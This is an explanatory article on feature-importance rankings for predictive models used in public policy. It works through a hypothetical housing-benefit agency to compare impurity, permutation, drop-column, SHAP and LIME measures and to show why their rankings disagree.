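# Feature-importance rankings as explanations of models used in public policy

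## Policy models and the importance lists that come with them

A feature-importance ranking lists the inputs to a predictive model in order of how much each one mattered under some measure. Software that builds such models usually produces a ranking automatically. Public agencies and policy researchers use these rankings to explain how a model works, defend decisions based on it, and argue about what causes problems such as homelessness or ill health. A ranking that is useful for one of these purposes may not be useful for another.

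### From past cases to a risk score

A hypothetical welfare agency pays housing benefit and wants to reach households before they lose their homes. It has a table of 40,000 past cases, one row per household. Most columns hold facts that the agency knew on a given date: the claimant's age, household income, the number of past address changes, the months of rent arrears. Each column that a model uses as an input is called a feature. Another column, the label, records whether the household lost its home within the following twelve months. Fitting a model to rows that already have labels is called supervised learning (Leist, Klee and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in the Social and Health Sciences*).

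The agency fits its model on most of the rows (the training set) and holds back the rest (the test set), because a model can reproduce the quirks of the rows it has seen and still do badly on new ones. Policy data should usually be split by date, with earlier rows used for training and later ones for testing. Drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explainable machine learning for public policy* that a purely random split can put information from the future into the training set.

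The fitted model gives each current household a score between 0 and 1. To act on the scores, the agency needs a cut-off, which often depends on staffing. Its advisers can take on 200 households a month, so the agency sorts the caseload by score and sets the cut-off at the 200th household. A household can therefore fall below the cut-off in March and above it in April with no change in its own circumstances. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe real programmes with the same constraint: a mental health outreach team that could reach only 200 people at a time and a rental inspection team that could visit about 300 buildings a month.

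The agency now has a policy model, meaning one trained on survey or administrative data and used to inform a public decision or a policy argument.

### What the software automates

An agency with nobody who can build such a model by hand might turn to automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many model types and settings and returns the best scorer with little human choice. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of the task. The software splits the data several ways into a part for fitting and a part for checking, and looks for the combination of algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss on the checking parts. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

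H2O AutoML is one such program. According to its documentation, *H2O AutoML*, users only need to point to a table and name the outcome column, though they can also limit the running time. Leist and colleagues report that by default it trains generalized linear models (relatives of ordinary regression), random forests and gradient-boosting machines (both typically collections of many decision trees), and neural networks. It then combines them into a stacked ensemble, a model whose inputs are the predictions of the other models. Leist and colleagues caution researchers attracted by the easy interface that substantial research still requires them to understand the methods in some detail.

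Data preparation is only partly automated. H2O's documentation lists preprocessing and feature design among the tasks the tool frees users to focus on, and *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) finds that existing systems typically treat preparation as secondary. So someone at the agency has already decided, for example, whether a move between two rooms in the same hostel counts as a change of address, and no importance list will show that decision.

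When the search ends, H2O ranks the candidates on a leaderboard by a single measure of accuracy or error, regardless of whether a person could read the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, the default is the area under the curve (AUC), which here would be the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen household that lost its home than to a randomly chosen one that did not. In the documentation's example, a stacked ensemble of all the models comes first with an AUC of 0.790, just ahead of the best single model at 0.785.

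People cannot read a stack of twenty models directly, so the software computes a post hoc explanation, an account of the model produced after training and separate from the rule that makes the predictions. The alternative is a directly interpretable model, such as a short points table or a small logistic regression, whose rule people can read.

AutoML products and related tools arrive at their lists by different routes:

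- H2O cannot compute variable importance for a stacked ensemble. If an ensemble tops the leaderboard, its page *Model Explainability* explains, the user sees the list for the best non-stacked model instead.
- AutoGluon's *feature_importance* function works on the best model itself by default. It shuffles one feature's values across rows and records how far performance drops.
- Amazon's Autopilot, according to AWS's *View model details*, plots aggregated SHAP values, which are each feature's shares of individual predictions under a rule from game theory.
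- Microsoft equips its Responsible AI dashboard with a second, tree-based model, trained to imitate the original, and computes SHAP values on the imitation.

With H2O's default display, then, the agency could be scoring households with one model and explaining the scores with a list from another. Pooling the component models' lists would not easily fix this. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) argues that there is no logical way to combine such importance scores into one for the ensemble, though measures that need only the ensemble's predictions, such as shuffling, avoid the problem.

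All these lists rank features by global importance, a score for how much a feature matters to a model over a whole population. A local attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one person's prediction, and H2O has a separate function for it. The two scores can rank features differently. For example, rent arrears may come first on the agency's global list while a particular claimant owes no rent. Her high score comes from five changes of address in two years, and her clean rent account lowers it. If she asked why the agency flagged her and it answered from the global list, it would wrongly cite rent arrears.

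### Three questions about rent arrears

Suppose the printed list ranks rent arrears first. A reader could take that ranking as a measure of any of three things. The first is model reliance, or how much this fitted model's output depends on arrears. The second is predictive information, or how much arrears help predict who will lose a home, whatever model the agency uses. The third is causal effect, or how many fewer households would lose their homes if the agency paid off the arrears.

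*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the differences exact by defining what makes a feature irrelevant in each sense. Here *f* is the model, *X* is the feature and *Y* is the outcome.

- The model does not depend on *X* if *f* gives the same output for any two cases that differ only in *X*.
- *X* carries no information if *Y* is statistically independent of it. This condition has two versions, since *X* may be uninformative on its own or uninformative once all the other features are known.
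- *X* has no causal effect if the distribution *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the same for every value *x*, where "do" means that somebody sets the feature to *x* and does not merely observe it there.

A feature can meet the first version of the information condition and fail the second. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a slightly noisy copy of another feature, which predicts the outcome well by itself but adds nothing once the original is known. If the agency records arrears both in months and in pounds, each column is roughly such a copy of the other. An official who wants to know whether arrears are associated with eviction needs the first version, and one deciding whether to keep paying for the data needs the second.

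If the agency's table also includes court claims by landlords, and arrears lead to eviction only through these claims, then arrears add nothing to a model that already has the claims column, and they may rank near the bottom of the list. Yet arrears predict eviction well on their own, and paying them off early would prevent many claims. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, simulated this pattern. A feature that affected the outcome only through a second feature received low SHAP importance, although changing it would have changed the outcome substantially.

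A feature can also rank high when changing it would have little effect on the outcome. Suppose job loss leads both to arrears and, some months later, to the loss of the home, but the table has no column for job loss. Arrears then act as a proxy for job loss and rise to the top of the list. A one-off grant would clear the debt, but the household still couldn't pay next month's rent, so the grant would do little to prevent the loss of the home. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports an example in which fitted models of energy use gave substantial importance to a personnel variable with no causal link to the target. The models performed well on test data but were poor at predicting what would happen if someone changed the inputs.

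A model can even rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, two identical columns are unrelated to the outcome, and the model subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, so the columns never affect a real prediction. But shuffling one column breaks the match and raises the model's mean squared error from 1 to 3. The model is contrived, but it proves that a high score under shuffling does not by itself show that a feature predicts anything.

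Whether a ranking should describe the model or the data depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of the Shapley calculation behind SHAP. The model-faithful version credits only features the model uses, and the data-faithful version also credits features correlated with them. They first took a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order that each version ranked them. The model-faithful order cut the predicted risk much faster, and a refused applicant would want to know which features do that. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the data-faithful version found more of the 40. Only the genes and random noise affected the response in that simulation, which we cannot assume of outcomes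 in administrative data. They also trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the data-faithful version still credited body mass index when they included it among the features to explain. That result is a reasonable description of the data, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the model works.

The lists that AutoML software prints mostly show how much a model relies on each feature. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that the shuffling measure reflects how important a feature is for a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, adds that importance does not imply a causal effect. To infer an effect from a list, the agency would also need, for example, a trial of arrears grants or defensible assumptions about what causes what.

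### What a ranking leaves out

A ranked importance list lacks at least three things a caseworker would need to understand how the model treats arrears, yet officials and vendors may present the list as the model's reasoning.

Importance rankings usually do not show whether raising a variable raises or lowers the prediction. Greenwell and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to 1 + 3*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ plus a little noise. Their measure makes *X*₂ about 1.65 times as important as *X*₁, close to the true ratio of 5 to 3, but both scores are positive even though raising *X*₁ raises the outcome and raising *X*₂ lowers it. Most readers will guess the sign correctly for rent arrears, but they may not for "number of contacts with the agency", since frequent contact could mark a household in trouble or one that is already getting help. SHAP values have a sign for each person, but the usual global ranking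 averages their absolute sizes and so discards it.

The importance list also omits thresholds. The model might treat all debts under two months' rent alike and raise the score steeply after that, perhaps because landlords tend to go to court at about that point. A household three weeks behind would then get the same score as an otherwise identical one that owes nothing, but the caseworker couldn't tell this from "rent arrears: 1st".

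A ranking also lists features one at a time, so it leaves out how they combine. Arrears might raise the score sharply for private tenants but hardly at all for tenants of a public landlord that seldom evicts. In the extreme case, each feature alone is useless but the pair predicts perfectly. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with two coin flips and an outcome that occurs when exactly one coin lands heads.

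Other displays can supply some of this information. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies across its range, and Greenwell and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the importance scores. It shows the direction of the average relationship and its thresholds, but it can mislead when features interact strongly, because an average over private and public tenants may describe neither group.

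### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Suppose a household scores 0.31 in a month when the cut-off is 0.34, gets no call from an adviser, and asks why. A complete explanation of the model would account for the 0.31. A justification of the decision would also have to address why the agency predicts loss of the home rather than, say, months spent in temporary housing, why it funds 200 places, whether it may fairly use the claimant's age, and whether a call helps the households with the highest scores. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that policymaking typically involves trade-offs between competing social values, whereas an algorithm needs an explicit objective. The agency made some of those trade-offs when it picked the label, before it trained any model.

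In most of the systems that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, a caseworker or counsellor decides whether to accept the model's recommendation and which kind of help to offer. Their reasons are part of the decision, but no explanation of the model includes them.

An importance list can still help in judging whether decisions are justified, mostly by revealing objections to them. If it shows that the scores depend heavily on a feature the agency has no right to use, that counts against every decision made with those scores. Evidence in favour of the decisions has to come largely from elsewhere. For example, to defend calling the top 200 households, the agency could withhold calls at random from some of them for a few months and compare how many in each group lost their homes.

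## How the main importance measures are computed

In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Liu and Yu (2026) name three common ways to rank a model's features: scores from decision trees, permutation importance and SHAP values. Of the 13 social science studies they tabulate, 10 used SHAP and one used permutation importance. A fourth measure, drop-column importance, requires retraining the model without the feature. If the scoring model is small enough, a reader can calculate all four measures by hand and see where they differ.

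### A score with a duplicate column

Suppose the housing agency gives each household points by the rule

score = 6*A* + 2*B*

where *A* is 1 if the agency has overpaid the household in the past and *B* is 1 if the claimant lives alone (each is 0 otherwise). Five per cent of households have a past overpayment and 50% of claimants live alone, and neither fact makes the other more likely. The agency's table has a third column, *C*, an exact copy of *B* from another register, which the score does not use. To keep the arithmetic clean, let the outcome equal the score for every household. The model then makes no errors, so nobody can blame an odd list on a poor fit.

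| Past overpayment (*A*) | Lives alone (*B* and *C*) | Households per 1,000 | Score and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 475 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 475 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 8 |

The outcome averages 1.30. Its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 2.71. *A* accounts for 6² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.71 of this, and *B* for 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00.

### Impurity importance and split counts

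A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "past overpayment or none", and predicts the average outcome of the training cases that end up in the same group. The software builds the tree one split at a time, trying the available features and keeping the split that most reduces impurity, the mixture of different outcomes within a group. The usual measure of impurity for numerical outcomes is the variance. For yes-or-no outcomes it is often the Gini index, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases with a "yes".

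When the software splits a group *t* into groups 1 and 2, the gain is

gain = (*n*ₜ/*n*) Var(*t*) − (*n*₁/*n*) Var(1) − (*n*₂/*n*) Var(2)

where *n* is the number of training cases and *n*ₜ, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers in each group. The impurity importance of a feature is the sum of the gains from every split that uses it. A random forest averages these sums over its trees. The split count is cruder: it is simply the number of splits that use the feature.

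Software now fits a tree to the agency's 1,000 households. Splitting by *A* first leaves one group with outcomes of 0 and 2 and another with outcomes of 6 and 8. Each group has a variance of 1.00, so the gain is 2.71 − 1.00 = 1.71. Splitting by *B* first would leave a variance of 1.71 in each group, a gain of 1.00, so the software starts with *A*. It then splits both groups by *B*. The larger group holds 95% of households and contributes a gain of 0.95, and the smaller one contributes 0.05, so *B* has an importance of 1.00. After these splits, the tree predicts every outcome exactly.

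*C* would have worked equally well at the last two splits, because it is identical to *B*. Software that breaks ties in favour of the first column gives 1.00 to *B* and 0 to *C*, and swapping the two columns would reverse those figures. If the software breaks ties at random in each group, one copy could get 0.95 and the other 0.05. Any given household gets the same prediction from all the trees, so none of these results is a miscalculation.

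In the same tree, *A* is used for one split and *B* for two (if both ties go to *B*), so living alone (*B*) ranks first by split count but second by gain.

Both measures record how the software used each feature when it built one particular tree or forest from its training data, so they measure model reliance only in that narrow sense. They don't apply to the agency's rule, which is a formula. The tree may rely on *C*, which the formula ignores, even though it matches the formula's scores for every household. Gain also tends to favour features with many distinct values, a bias seen in simulations.

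### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the shuffling measure that AutoGluon reports, and it works for any model that turns features into predictions. The importance of feature *j* is the rise in error when an analyst shuffles its column among the cases and leaves everything else in place:

PFI(*j*) = E[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X̃*ⱼ, *X*₋ⱼ))] − E[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X*))]

Here *L* is the loss, *X̃*ⱼ is the shuffled column, *X*₋ⱼ stands for the other features, and E is the average over cases. The model does not change.

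*xplainfi* traces the measure to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Breiman scored each tree on cases held out from its training, after shuffling the feature's values once at random. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) apply the idea to a whole model of any kind. They replace the single shuffle with an average over every way of pairing one case's value of the feature with another case's remaining values, so the result does not depend on one shuffle. They also prefer a ratio to a difference. The ratio is 2 if shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss, and 1 if the loss stays the same. The agency's score has no error before the shuffle, so the ratio would require dividing by zero, and only the difference works here.

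Shuffling *A* gives each household the overpayment record of a household chosen at random. A household loses a record it should have in 0.05 × 0.95 of cases and gains one it should not have in 0.95 × 0.05, so 9.5% of households end up with the wrong value. Each wrong value moves the score by 6 points, a squared error of 36, so the importance of *A* is 0.095 × 36 = 3.42. Shuffling *B* gives half the households the wrong value and moves each of their scores by 2 points, so its importance is 0.5 × 4 = 2.00. Shuffling *C* changes no score, so its importance is 0.

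These figures measure model reliance. Fisher and colleagues used that term instead of "importance" to make clear that they meant what a prediction model uses to achieve its accuracy. *C* predicts the outcome exactly as well as *B* does, so its zero does not mean that it is uninformative. Ewald and colleagues prove that a zero implies no association with the outcome under certain conditions. One condition is that the feature is independent of the others, which *C* is not, because it is a copy of another feature.

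A variant called conditional permutation importance addresses predictive information instead, by shuffling a feature only among cases that match on the other features. All households with the same value of *C* also have the same value of *B*, so this shuffle leaves *B* unchanged and its importance falls to 0. *A* keeps its 3.42 because *B* and *C* give no information about a household's overpayment record. Ewald and colleagues show that a feature with a non-zero score under this variant always adds information about the outcome beyond what the other features supply. With many features, however, few real households match exactly, so the analyst needs a second model of how the features are related. *xplainfi* offers several such models, each with its own trade-offs.

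### Drop-column importance

For drop-column importance, the analyst deletes the feature, trains the model again, and compares the two errors:

drop-column(*j*) = E[*L*(*Y*, *f*₋ⱼ(*X*₋ⱼ))] − E[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X*))]

where *f*₋ⱼ is the new model, trained without feature *j* by the same procedure. Statisticians also call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It can be expensive. An agency that found its model with an AutoML search over 30 features would need 30 further searches to apply the measure to the full procedure.

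Without *A*, the best rule is 2*B* + 0.30, where 0.30 is the average contribution of the missing 6*A*. This rule is 0.30 too high for the 95% of households with no overpayment and 5.70 too low for the other 5%. Its mean squared error is 0.95 × 0.30² + 0.05 × 5.70² = 1.71, which is the drop-column importance of *A*. The permutation figure is exactly twice as large because the original model still applies 6*A* to the shuffled overpayment records, some of which are wrong, whereas the retrained model uses the average contribution.

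Without *B*, the retrained model uses *C* and still makes no errors, so the importance of *B* is 0. The importance of *C* is 0 for the same reason. Deleting both columns, however, raises the error by 1.00, so an official who deleted both because of these zeros would be making a mistake. Ewald and colleagues describe a version of the measure that drops a group of features at once, which would show this increase.

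Drop-column importance gives *B* a score of 0 even though the agency's model uses *B* for every household, so it does not measure how much that model relies on *B*. More generally, Fisher and colleagues write that the measure compares two models and so cannot describe how much either one relies on a feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because both models come from the same fitting procedure.

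This measure assesses whether a feature adds predictive information when the other features are already known. According to Ewald and colleagues, a non-zero score implies that it does if both models are the best possible for the chosen loss. To assess how informative a feature is by itself, they describe training a model on that feature alone and measuring how much it improves on predicting the average for everyone. In the example, this gives *A* a score of 1.71 and *B* and *C* scores of 1.00 each.

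### SHAP and the average over orderings

SHAP starts from a single prediction. For example, a household with a past overpayment whose claimant lives alone scores 8, which is 6.70 above the average of 1.30. SHAP divides that gap among the three features.

The method borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which here are the features. A value function *v*(*S*) gives the expected score when only the features in the set *S* are known. With nothing known, *v* is 1.30. Suppose the analyst reveals the features in the order *A*, *B*, *C*. Learning of the overpayment (*A*) raises the expected score to 7, a contribution of 5.70. Learning that the claimant lives alone (*B*) raises it to 8, a contribution of 1.00. The copy (*C*) contributes 0.

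In general, a feature's contribution depends on what came before it. If *C* came first, it might receive credit that *B* received in the first ordering. The Shapley value removes the dependence on any one ordering by averaging over all of them. With *M* features there are *M*! orderings (six, for three features), and the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

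where the sum runs over the orderings and *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in each.

Many orderings share the same *S*, which allows a shorter sum. The |*S*| features before *i* can appear in |*S*|! different orders and the *M* − |*S*| − 1 features after it in (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Grouping the terms gives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

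where the sum now runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/6 for each case in which one particular feature precedes it, and 1/3 when it comes last.

Within any single ordering, each contribution starts where the last one ended, so the contributions add up to the whole gap, and so do their averages. Simpler rules can lack this property. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Shapley value with the leave-one-out contribution, which is the effect of removing a feature when all the others are present. If *B* and *C* can substitute for each other, as in the conditional version of the calculation below, the leave-one-out contribution of each is 0, and the features account for only 5.70 of the 6.70 gap.

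Researchers had used Shapley values to explain regression models long before SHAP, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing them, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) with first applying them to individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and impose three requirements:

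- The numbers must add up to the prediction, counting from the base value.
- A missing feature must get 0.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of value function open. That choice determines the result for the duplicate column.

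To rank features globally, the analyst computes the individual values for every person and averages their absolute sizes for each feature. The exact calculation sums over subsets of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so practical software uses shortcuts. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several from the original SHAP paper, including sampling the combinations, fitting a weighted regression to them, and using the structure of particular model types.

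The SHAP calculation does not use the outcomes. If the agency replaced the outcomes in its table with random numbers, the SHAP values for its score would not change, but the expected permutation importance of every feature would drop to 0.

### Two ways to treat absent features

A model cannot run with inputs missing, so to compute *v*(*S*), the analyst has to fill in the features outside *S* with plausible values and average the resulting scores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) identifies two ways of doing this as by far the most popular.

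The marginal method draws the absent features independently of the known ones. The analyst takes every row in the table, overwrites the known features with this household's values, and averages the model's scores. The conditional method draws the absent features to fit the known ones, by averaging only over rows that already match the household on those features. With *X*ᵣ for the features outside *S*, the two formulas are

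marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]

Suppose only *C* is known, and it is 1. Under the marginal method the analyst writes a 1 into column *C* of all 1,000 rows. The model does not use that column, so the average score remains 1.30. Under the conditional method the analyst keeps the 500 rows in which *C* is already 1. Those claimants all live alone, so *B* is also 1 and the average is 2.30. The full set of values for the household that scores 8 is:

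| Known features | *v*, marginal | *v*, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| *A* | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| *B* | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| *C* | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| *A* and *B* | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| *A* and *C* | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| *B* and *C* | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All three | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Revealing *A* adds 5.70 at every point in both columns, so its SHAP value for this household is 5.70. In the marginal column, *B* always adds 1.00 and *C* always adds 0. In the conditional column, whichever of the two copies is revealed first adds 1.00 and the other adds 0. Each is revealed first in half of the orderings, so each has a SHAP value of 0.50.

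The SHAP values for the other households follow the same pattern. For a linear score with coefficients *β*, the marginal SHAP value of feature *i* reduces to *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − the average of *x*ᵢ). For *A*, this is 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 for the 5% with an overpayment and 6 × (−0.05) = −0.30 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is 0.05 × 5.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.57. For *B*, the SHAP value is 1.00 or −1.00, so the mean absolute value is 1.00. Under the conditional method, the mean absolute value for *A* is still 0.57, while *B* and *C* each have values of 0.50 or −0.50 and a mean absolute value of 0.50.

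These two methods are the model-faithful and data-faithful versions that Chen and colleagues compared, so the marginal list measures how much the model relies on each feature. The conditional list measures how much information each feature gives about the score. It approximates how much information the feature gives about the outcome only to the extent that the score is accurate.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal method is the right one. They distinguish the facts about a person from the program's inputs. A clerk can change the entry in column *C* without changing whether the claimant lives alone, and doing so would change no score. In their own minimal example, a model returns its first input and ignores the second, which is an exact copy. The conditional method gives the ignored copy a value of plus or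 minus 1/4, and the marginal method gives it 0. They describe the marginal calculation as causal, but it covers only the effect of the program's inputs on its output.

An auditor may have good reason to prefer the conditional value. Suppose the law forbids the agency to score people on whether they live alone, so the agency switches from column *B* to column *C*. Every household's score stays the same. The marginal value of *B* falls from 1.00 to 0, as though the agency had complied, while the conditional value stays at 0.50. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values this way, because they can expose a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. They add that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also find stand-ins for the feature.

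*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), shows that the conditional method's results depend on which columns the analyst includes, even when the columns are redundant. If the agency computes conditional SHAP for all three columns, *A* (0.57) ranks above *B* (0.50). If it leaves *C* out of the explanation, *B* rises to 1.00 and ranks first, though the model's scores have not changed. One proposed remedy is to use causal knowledge. If *C* is known to be derived from *B*, the analyst averages only over orderings in which *B* comes before *C*, so that *B* gets all the credit the two would otherwise share. The result then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. They find the marginal method no safer, because it scores impossible households,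 such as one in which *B* is 0 and *C* is 1, and so depends on how the model extrapolates.

A ranking labeled "SHAP" may come from either the conditional or the marginal method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then proposed estimating them as if the features were independent, which amounts to the marginal method. Kumar and colleagues find this mismatch between definition and computation in Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version. The original version for tree models estimated conditional expectations, but from information stored in the trees, so it could not credit a column that no tree had used. For others to interpret its SHAP ranking, an agency would therefore need to state the method and preferably the software version.

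### LIME

LIME, another widely used method, also explains one prediction at a time. It generates artificial cases around the person's case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the person's. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how far *g* departs from the original model *f*, π gives the closeness weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

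Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of weights and penalty makes this regression return Shapley values. LIME's choices are rules of thumb and generally give different numbers. LIME measures the model's reliance on each feature, but only for cases similar to one person's. The agency's rule applies the same linear formula to every household, so LIME recovers the coefficients 6, 2 and 0 each time, provided the artificial cases vary *B* and *C* separately and the penalty is switched off. For a model with thresholds, the coefficients could differ between claimants.

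### Why the lists disagree

All the global lists below describe the same 1,000 households and identical predictions.

| Measure | *A* | *B* | *C* | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 1.71 | 1.00 or 0 | 0 or 1.00 | Reliance of the fitted tree |
| Permutation importance | 3.42 | 2.00 | 0 | Model reliance |
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0 | Model reliance |
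| Mean absolute conditional SHAP | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Information about the score |
| Drop-column importance | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | Predictive information beyond the other features |
| Training on one feature alone | 1.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Predictive information by itself |

Permutation importance and marginal SHAP both measure model reliance, but they rank *A* and *B* in opposite orders because permutation importance here uses squared error, while marginal SHAP averages absolute values. The marginal SHAP values for *A* are 5.70 for a few households and −0.30 for the rest. Their mean absolute value is 0.57, but their mean square is 1.71, because squaring magnifies the rare large values. For *B*, every value is 1.00 or −1.00, so both averages are 1.00. If the analyst reran permutation importance with absolute error, the scores would be 0.095 × 6 = 0.57 for *A* and 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 for *B*, the same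 as the marginal SHAP scores.

Neither way of averaging is more correct in general. Living alone makes more difference to the typical household's score, while a past overpayment makes much more difference to the scores of a small minority. One average may suit the agency's use of the scores better than the other. If its advisers can call 50 households in every 1,000, they will call the 50 with the highest scores, which are exactly those with a past overpayment. Whether a claimant lives alone then affects none of the decisions, so a SHAP chart that put living alone first would mislead readers about who gets a call, even though it described the scores accurately.

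The scores for *B* and *C* vary between measures for a different reason. The two columns are identical, so they carry the same information about the outcome under any definition. Where permutation importance, marginal SHAP and impurity importance score them differently, the difference must come from how the model uses its inputs or how the software broke a tie. The other three measures give both columns the same score, which is 0.50, 0 or 1.00 depending on whether copies share the credit, cancel each other out, or each count in full.

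Specialists still dispute how far measures of model reliance can also support conclusions about the data. One dispute concerns SAGE, which applies the Shapley average to a model's accuracy instead of to a single prediction. When absent features are drawn by the marginal method, SAGE gives *A* 1.71, *B* 1.00 and *C* 0. Ewald and colleagues link non-zero values of the function behind marginal SAGE to a feature's association with the outcome on its own, provided that the features are independent and the model is optimal. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls that interpretation inaccurate. It argues that a well-fitted model has already left out features that add nothing to the others, so marginal SAGE relates to the information a feature adds beyond the others. It attributes the error partly to the labels, because in its account the "marginal"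 version relates to conditional association and the "conditional" version to marginal association. Neither interpretation fits exact copies well, because *B* and *C* are equally informative in both senses but *B* scores 1.00 and *C* scores 0.

None of the measures addresses causal effect, since each requires only the table and a model or a procedure for training one.

### Reversing the rule for past overpayments

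Now change one sign, so that the rule becomes

score = −6*A* + 2*B*

and let the outcome follow the new score. A past overpayment used to add 6 points and now subtracts 6.

Every figure in the table above stays the same. A wrong overpayment record still moves the score by 6 points, and the squared error is still 36, so permutation importance remains 3.42. The variance due to *A* is still 1.71, so its scores from the tree, from dropping the column and from training on *A* alone are unchanged too. The SHAP values for *A* become −5.70 and 0.30, but their mean absolute value is still 0.57. The scores for *B* and *C* stay the same because nothing about those features has changed.

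Under the first rule, the 50 households in every 1,000 with a past overpayment have the highest scores and get the advisers' calls. Under the second, they have the lowest scores, −4 or −6, and would be called last. An agency could switch from one rule to the other and publish exactly the same importance list, and the list would be accurate both times. The change would show up in the individual SHAP values, in LIME's coefficient for *A*, and in the formula.

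## Proofs and simulations in which the right answer is known

The correct importance ranking is unknown for real administrative data, so researchers test importance measures by writing the model, or the rule that generates the data, themselves. They then know which features matter and in which direction, and can check whether a measure recovers this.

### Reading a direction from a SHAP value

When the agency reversed its rule for past overpayments, the individual SHAP values changed sign and revealed the switch. That worked because the rule adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact. Other models are less tidy. Here are three whose score depends only on months of rent arrears, for an agency whose households are spread evenly over the five values:

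| Months of arrears | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model Q | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model R | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.26 under all three models, and a household two months behind always scores 0.30, so its SHAP value for arrears is +0.04 under each model. Paying off one month would lower the score to 0.20 under P, as a caseworker might infer from the SHAP value, but would raise it to 0.40 under Q and leave it at 0.30 under R.

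*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP is both, and so is Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks.

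The theorem concerns one exact question. A user sees the attributions for one person and has to choose between two accounts of how the model responds when one feature moves a little from that person's value, for example "the score rises" and "the score falls". Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user switches to the second when that is true. Both figures refer to the model on which the user's method of choosing does worst. The result is

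specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading SHAP values can do better.

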